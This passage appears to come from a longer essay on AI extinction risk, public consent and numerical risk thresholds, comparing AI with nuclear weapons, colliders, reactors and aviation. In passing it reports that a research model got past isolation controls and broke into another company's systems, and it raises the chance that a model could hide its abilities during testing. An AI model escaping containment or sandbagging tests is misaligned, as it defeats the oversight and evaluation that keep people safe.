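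Many Americans distrust the companies and politicians who might decide whether to accept AI risk. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63% of registered voters lack faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, and 39% of adults told AP-NORC that neither party can be trusted to handle it well. This distrust may be an argument for assemblies and referendums, which rely less on politicians.

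Voters might also reject every proposal. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that many people think citizens are far too cautious about nuclear power and genetically modified crops. The patient would have good reason to resent a public that let her die out of exaggerated fear. Yet a collective refusal by the people exposed to the risk differs from the stalemate Hansson feared, in which any one person could stop a project that nearly everyone wanted.

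Cremer and Kemp worry more that governments would use the threat of extinction to avoid public control. They point out that the United States responded to the danger of nuclear war by letting the president alone order a nuclear attack. They also cite a study which found that more people died in natural disasters where the executive had more emergency powers, even after allowing for the size of the disaster. If a few security officials secretly approved an AI launch, a government would have authorised it, but the public would have had no more say than if a company had decided alone.

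### Whether silence already counts

A developer might reply that the public has already decided to allow its work, since the work is legal and voters could have elected people who would ban it but haven't.

Locke thought that anyone who lives in a country, or even travels on its roads, tacitly agrees to obey its laws. David Hume replied in 1748 that we might as well say a man freely accepts a captain's authority by staying on a ship, though he was carried aboard asleep and would drown if he left. People can sometimes escape laws they dislike by emigrating, but this would not protect them from an extinction-level risk.

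Silence is better evidence of agreement when people know about a proposal, can easily object and expect their objection to matter. For example, the chair of a meeting may ask whether anyone objects and take silence as agreement. No government has put an extinction risk from AI to its public in this way. The public hasn't been especially silent, either. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 65% of Americans think the government has done "too little" to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans.

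Voters choose between candidates who each have policies on dozens of issues, so a party can win an election without majority support for its AI policy. Suppose a party wins 55% of the vote because of its tax plans, but half its voters and everyone who voted against it dislike its AI policy. Only 27.5% of voters then support that policy. This weakens the developer's best evidence of authorisation, which is that Americans elected a president who opposes slowing down AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 31% of adults approved of how Trump is handling AI.

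Existing law gives developers an even weaker argument. Legislators who have never voted on a risk haven't approved it, and most laws that apply to AI companies date from before anyone in government took the risk of extinction seriously. A parliament that debated the danger openly and then voted to allow a launch would have a far better claim to speak for its citizens. Its members would also have to decide how large a chance of killing everyone to allow.

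## Numerical limits on acceptable risk

A risk threshold is a probability of harm above which an activity is not allowed. Regulators already set such limits for reactors and aircraft, and a parliament would be setting one if it decided how large a chance of killing everyone to allow. A company that can show it stays below the limit doesn't need permission from the people it exposes to the risk and doesn't have to pay them for it. For an AI developer whose system is safe, this standard would be much easier to meet than universal consent.

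The 10% risk in the running example far exceeds every limit discussed below. It is harder to say what risk would be low enough, and how anyone could know that a developer had reached it.

### Compton's three in a million

Popular accounts credit the physicist Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, with the first numerical limit on an extinction-level risk. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Compton decided that the project should proceed only if the chance of an atomic bomb vaporising the world was below three in a million. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so this limit would have allowed almost 7,000 expected deaths.

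The figure of three in a million comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* reports it as one in three million, which is nine times stricter. Buck probably wrote "three in a million", since people usually quote her article that way. But Compton may not have used a number at all. Salisbury CND (2025), a British peace group, quotes him via Toby Ord's *The Precipice* as demanding a "firm and reliable conclusion" that the bombs could not explode the air or the sea.

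The physicist Hans Bethe found unjustified assumptions in the calculation that had started the worry, and said he never believed in the danger. Three of his colleagues wrote a report that found no danger even at generously high temperatures, but it is dated 1946, the year after the test, and according to Nautilus it stayed classified until 1973. Until then, the people whose lives the project had put at risk couldn't check whether it had met Compton's standard.

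### Kent and the colliders

Physicists faced a similar question before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened near New York in 2000. Some people feared that it might create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that could turn everything it touched into more of itself and eventually consume the Earth. Two groups of physicists answered with theoretical arguments and evidence from nature. For example, cosmic rays have been causing violent collisions on the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. One group used astronomical evidence to put the chance of catastrophe below two in 100 million.

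In 2004 the physicist Adrian Kent objected that this bound was much too high to reassure anyone. With six billion people alive, it allowed up to 120 expected deaths, and the other group's most cautious bound allowed 60,000. Nobody would approve an experiment expected to kill 120 bystanders. Kent calculated that, to be consistent with official policy on radiation hazards, the risk could be no higher than about one in a thousand trillion (10^-15) a year, even if future generations counted for nothing.

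Kent thought people had accepted the bounds because the numbers looked small, without multiplying them by the number of lives at stake. He wasn't arguing that the collider was dangerous. A bound is only the highest risk that the evidence leaves open, and there were theoretical reasons to think the real risk was far lower.

AI developers would struggle to produce even a bound like this, because they have no equivalent of the Moon, where comparable events have already occurred naturally billions of times.

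### Reactors and aircraft

American nuclear regulators use a benchmark of one in 10,000 per year for the chance of serious damage to a given reactor's core. Aviation authorities want each type of failure that would bring down an airliner to have a chance of at most about one in a billion per hour of flight. The table shows what these limits would mean if each failure killed eight billion people.

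| Limit | Probability | Expected deaths if a failure killed everyone |
|---|---|---|
| US benchmark for reactor core damage | 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year | 800,000 |
| Compton's limit, in Buck's account | 3 in a million for the project | 24,000 |
| One in a million | 1 in a million | 8,000 |
| Aircraft failure | 1 in a billion per flight hour | 8 |
| Kent's limit for colliders | 1 in 1,000 trillion per year | 0.000008 |

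A developer therefore can't simply use the nuclear industry's risk limits. Damage to a reactor core may kill nobody, and an airliner carries a few hundred people. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has a separate limit for large accidents. An industrial site may not have more than a one-in-5,000 chance a year of killing 50 people at once. If we keep the expected deaths the same and raise the death toll to eight billion, the limit becomes about one in 800 billion a year.

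Häggström thinks a one-in-a-million risk of extinction, which amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, is an awful lot for a single product and should weigh very seriously against it. But he won't forbid the risk on that ground alone, because decision theorists still disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses. Including Bostrom's estimate of 10^16 future people raises the expected toll from 8,000 to 10 billion. With those people included, even Kent's limit would allow ten expected deaths a year.

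Another advantage of industrial limits is that people can find out when the estimates behind them were wrong. At least five large power reactors have melted down in roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. That rate is higher than the American benchmark, although some of those reactors never had to meet it. Engineers examined the wrecks and changed their designs and procedures.

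### Aaronson's Faust parameter

The 2% limit for AI comes from Aaronson's *Should GPT exist?*, a blog post he wrote in February 2023 while working on safety at OpenAI. He defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest chance of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He confessed that his own "might be as high as 0.02".

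In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson explained that his figure of about 2% was the risk he would accept, though some readers had taken it for his estimate of the danger. He separately estimated a chance of about 2% that the race to build AI plays a central part in human extinction. He thought the race at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, and concluded that research should proceed with extreme caution.

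He gave several reasons for letting AI development continue. One is curiosity about questions such as what preceded the Big Bang, which he thinks a powerful enough AI might answer. Another is the history of nuclear power. Its opponents in the 1970s and 1980s were sure they were saving the world, but he argues that they left everyone more dependent on fossil fuels by making nuclear plants slow and expensive to build. He also hopes AI could help with other dangers, such as nuclear war and climate change, which he thinks already made the chance of an existential catastrophe this century much higher than 2%.

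Curiosity is a poor reason to risk other people's lives, even if it is a good reason to risk your own. In a world of 8 billion people, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths. A farmer who has never wondered about the Big Bang would get little in return for bearing that risk.

The nuclear example is much stronger. For the same amount of electricity, coal has killed hundreds of times as many people as nuclear power, even counting Chernobyl and Fukushima. A limit based only on the risks of the new technology can therefore lead to more deaths. But a country that was too cautious about nuclear power can still build the plants later.

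If other dangers are as large as Aaronson thinks, a limit on AI risk alone could make extinction more likely. If humanity faced a 5% chance of extinction from other causes, and AI would halve it while adding a 2% risk of its own, the total would fall to about 4.5%. A 1% limit on AI risk would then block a project that reduced the overall risk. A developer who used this argument would need evidence that its system would reduce the other risks, and that a slower and safer project couldn't do the same.

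### Why the limit has to cover the total

Häggström warns that accepting a 2% risk for each new model separately would soon make extinction likely. A much smaller risk per model also accumulates, but more slowly. If n releases each carry an independent risk p, the chance that at least one kills everyone is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Number of releases | Total risk at 2% each | Total risk at 0.1% each |
|---|---|---|
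| 1 | 2% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 18% | 1% |
| 35 | 51% | 3.4% |
| 100 | 87% | 9.5% |

The risks may not be independent. If the only danger were one flaw that all the models shared, surviving the first release would show that the flaw wasn't fatal, and the total risk would stay near 2%. But new models are usually more capable than their predecessors and may be dangerous in new ways. A limit on the total risk works whether or not the risks are independent.

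Aviation authorities already set a limit on total risk and divide it among types of failure. Older aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused around a tenth of these accidents. The authorities decided that new designs should do no worse, which allowed one accident from system failures per ten million flight hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 types of failure that could destroy it and gave each an equal share, which produced the limit of one in a billion per flight hour.

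Dividing a 2% total equally among 35 AI releases would allow each a risk of about 0.06%. An authority would have to assign these shares, because companies that set their own could together easily exceed the total. It would also need to know how many releases to expect, and to stop companies from counting several new systems as one.

A society that wants to limit total risk has to set that limit in advance and not restart the count after each safe release. Developers would also be tempted to restart it, because after 34 safe releases the earlier risks are in the past and the next launch adds only 2%. Each decision looks as reasonable as the first, but a society that reasons this way every time has in effect adopted the per-release limit.

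### What AI thresholds measured in 2025 and 2026

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) reports a late-2025 survey of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. In this Delphi survey, experts answered anonymously, saw each other's reasons and could revise their answers. If companies and governments carried on as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. Dangerous capabilities, such as deception and weapons design, had the highest estimate, at 21.5%. Even with practical precautions, the experts put five risks above 10% and all 24 above 5%.

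Saeri and colleagues counted more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe, so their figures aren't estimates of extinction risk. They also didn't propose a limit on acceptable risk. They describe their 10% line as a convenient reference level and warn that small changes in the definitions could move a risk across it.

OpenAI's thresholds are mostly about what a model can do. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI doesn't release a model with a "High" dangerous capability until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and a "Critical" capability requires such safeguards during development too. OpenAI's leaders decide whether to approve the safeguards, with oversight from a board committee. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising this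 framework after its Astra model came close to the Critical level for hacking.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) covers what Californian law calls catastrophic risk and European law calls systemic risk. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the threshold is a foreseeable incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. This threshold defines how large a harm must be to trigger extra care, but doesn't specify how improbable the harm has to be.

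### Safety cases

Some industries require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any company continues a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its behaviour. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

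*OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that OpenAI wants several senior managers to review each safety case, with any one of them able to veto the training run. Vetoes are evidently workable in a small group. But these managers work for the company that profits from the run, and the people exposed to the risk are not represented among them.

OpenAI went further in November with *Managing frontier AI risk*, which requires a model to pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) adds that the company may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short. According to the rules, OpenAI can't yet rely on a model's alignment alone to prevent harm during training, so the quality of its other safeguards is crucial. Its isolation controls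 had failed in July, when a research model got past them and broke into another company's systems.

All of this moves the burden of proof towards the developer, as Häggström wanted, but the developer still chooses the standard and judges its own compliance. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a later proposal to require every developer to show adequate safeguards before passing agreed limits on capability. OpenAI did not specify the exact threshold.

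### Whether anyone can show that the risk is low

To be 95% confident that something fails less than once in a million trials, you need about three million trials without a failure, and those trials have to resemble real use. Häggström points out that no finite set of tests can cover every situation a released model will meet, and that a model clever enough to recognise a test might hide what it can do. Testers also have to use the model before they know whether it is safe.

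Aircraft engineers can't directly test for a one-in-a-billion failure, so they measure how often individual parts fail and calculate how often several would fail together. This works because they understand how the parts interact. Nobody understands the inside of a large AI model nearly as well.

In 2010 Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg argued that a tiny estimated probability is only as trustworthy as the argument behind it. A safety case might put the chance of disaster at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a one-in-1,000 chance of disaster if it is, the overall risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the stated figure. The American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo in 1954 is an example of a flawed calculation. It released about two and a half times the expected energy because its designers had wrongly assumed that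 one form of lithium would hardly react.

Forecasts also provide estimates of AI risk, but they vary too much to settle whether the risk is below a given limit. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good forecasting record, gave 0.38%. A limit of 1% would therefore forbid AI development if the experts' estimate were used, but allow it if the superforecasters' were.

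### Precaution and the burden of proof

When the evidence can't show whether a project exceeds the limit, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. Aaronson suggested that wonder should outweigh fear until the harm from language models reaches perhaps 0.001% of the harm people accept from cars, power saws and toasters. Cars kill about 1.2 million people a year, and 0.001% of that is 12 deaths. This rule is reasonable for harms that build up gradually, but an extinction-level risk may cause no deaths until it kills everyone, so waiting for deaths gives no protection against it.

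Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law obliges states to regulate the risk of extinction from AI. They base this duty on the human right to life and the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty about a serious and irreversible harm is no excuse for postponing preventive measures. They argue that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, though they accept that lawyers still debate its exact content. Even if states have this duty, it doesn't determine whether they should ban, inspect or delay a system.

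The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long argued that a strong precautionary principle contradicts itself, because precautions carry risks too. Taken literally, the principle would forbid both launching an AI that might kill everyone and blocking one that might cure cancer. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he defended a narrower anti-catastrophe principle. Under it, regulators should take special care to prevent the worst outcome when it would be catastrophic and nobody can assign reliable probabilities, while still considering the precautions' cost and the new dangers they create.

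AI fits these conditions better than most technologies do, and regulators could follow Sunstein's principle when a numerical limit is impossible to apply. But they would still have to decide which worst cases are realistic enough to count, and how many deaths from delayed medicine are too many to accept for more safety.

### Who chooses the number, and whether benefits should raise it

Compton and Aaronson each used their own judgement to choose a limit. Häggström describes the Faust parameter as an individual matter and declines to give his own, saying only that it is far below the present risk, which he thinks is in double digits. But a launch exposes everyone to the same risk, so only one limit can apply. If it is the limit of the most cautious person alive, everyone has a veto again. If it is the median, half of humanity faces more risk than it would accept, and the choice needs the kind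 of public authority that a vote can give, which a developer that picks its own limit lacks, however careful it is.

People accept more risk for larger benefits, and the economists' payment models produced different limits for different gains. It would be odd to apply the same limit to a system that cures cancer and one that writes advertisements. But if the limit rises without restriction as the promised benefits grow, developers have a reason to exaggerate them, and the standard becomes cost-benefit analysis again.

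British safety regulators generally treat a risk of death above one in 10,000 a year to a member of the public as intolerable, whatever the benefits. They regard a risk below about one in a million a year as broadly acceptable. Between the two, a company may go ahead for the benefits, but must keep reducing the risk until further safety would cost grossly more than it is worth. For AI, both limits would have to be far lower, because they apply to one person's risk of death, not to a risk of killing everyone at once. The structure still seems right, because large benefits can justify some extra risk but never an unlimited amount.

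### Whether a low risk still needs consent

If the risk of extinction is one in a billion, it would be absurd to require consent from all eight billion people. But if the developer could remove that risk with an hour's work and doesn't, it leaves eight expected deaths in place to save an hour. People could fairly object to that, even though the risk is below almost any limit. So a low probability can make individual consent unnecessary, but people can still expect the developer to take easy precautions and publish its evidence.

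A low risk also makes the other tests easier to pass. Even Clara, who wouldn't accept a 10% risk for any payment, would accept a 1% risk for tripled consumption. The remaining objections would come mostly from people who gain nothing, or who don't want the technology however low the risk.

Consent can still affect how low the limit should be. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr compared accident statistics and concluded that people accept risks about a thousand times greater from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from those imposed on them. Later researchers disputed his figures, but the distinction between chosen and imposed risks is hard to reject. A mountaineer may take a 2% risk of dying on a climb, but that doesn't entitle a stranger to expose her to the same risk at home. Aaronson's 2% is a limit he would accept for himself, so even people who share his curiosity have reason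 to demand a much lower one from a company that hasn't asked for their consent.
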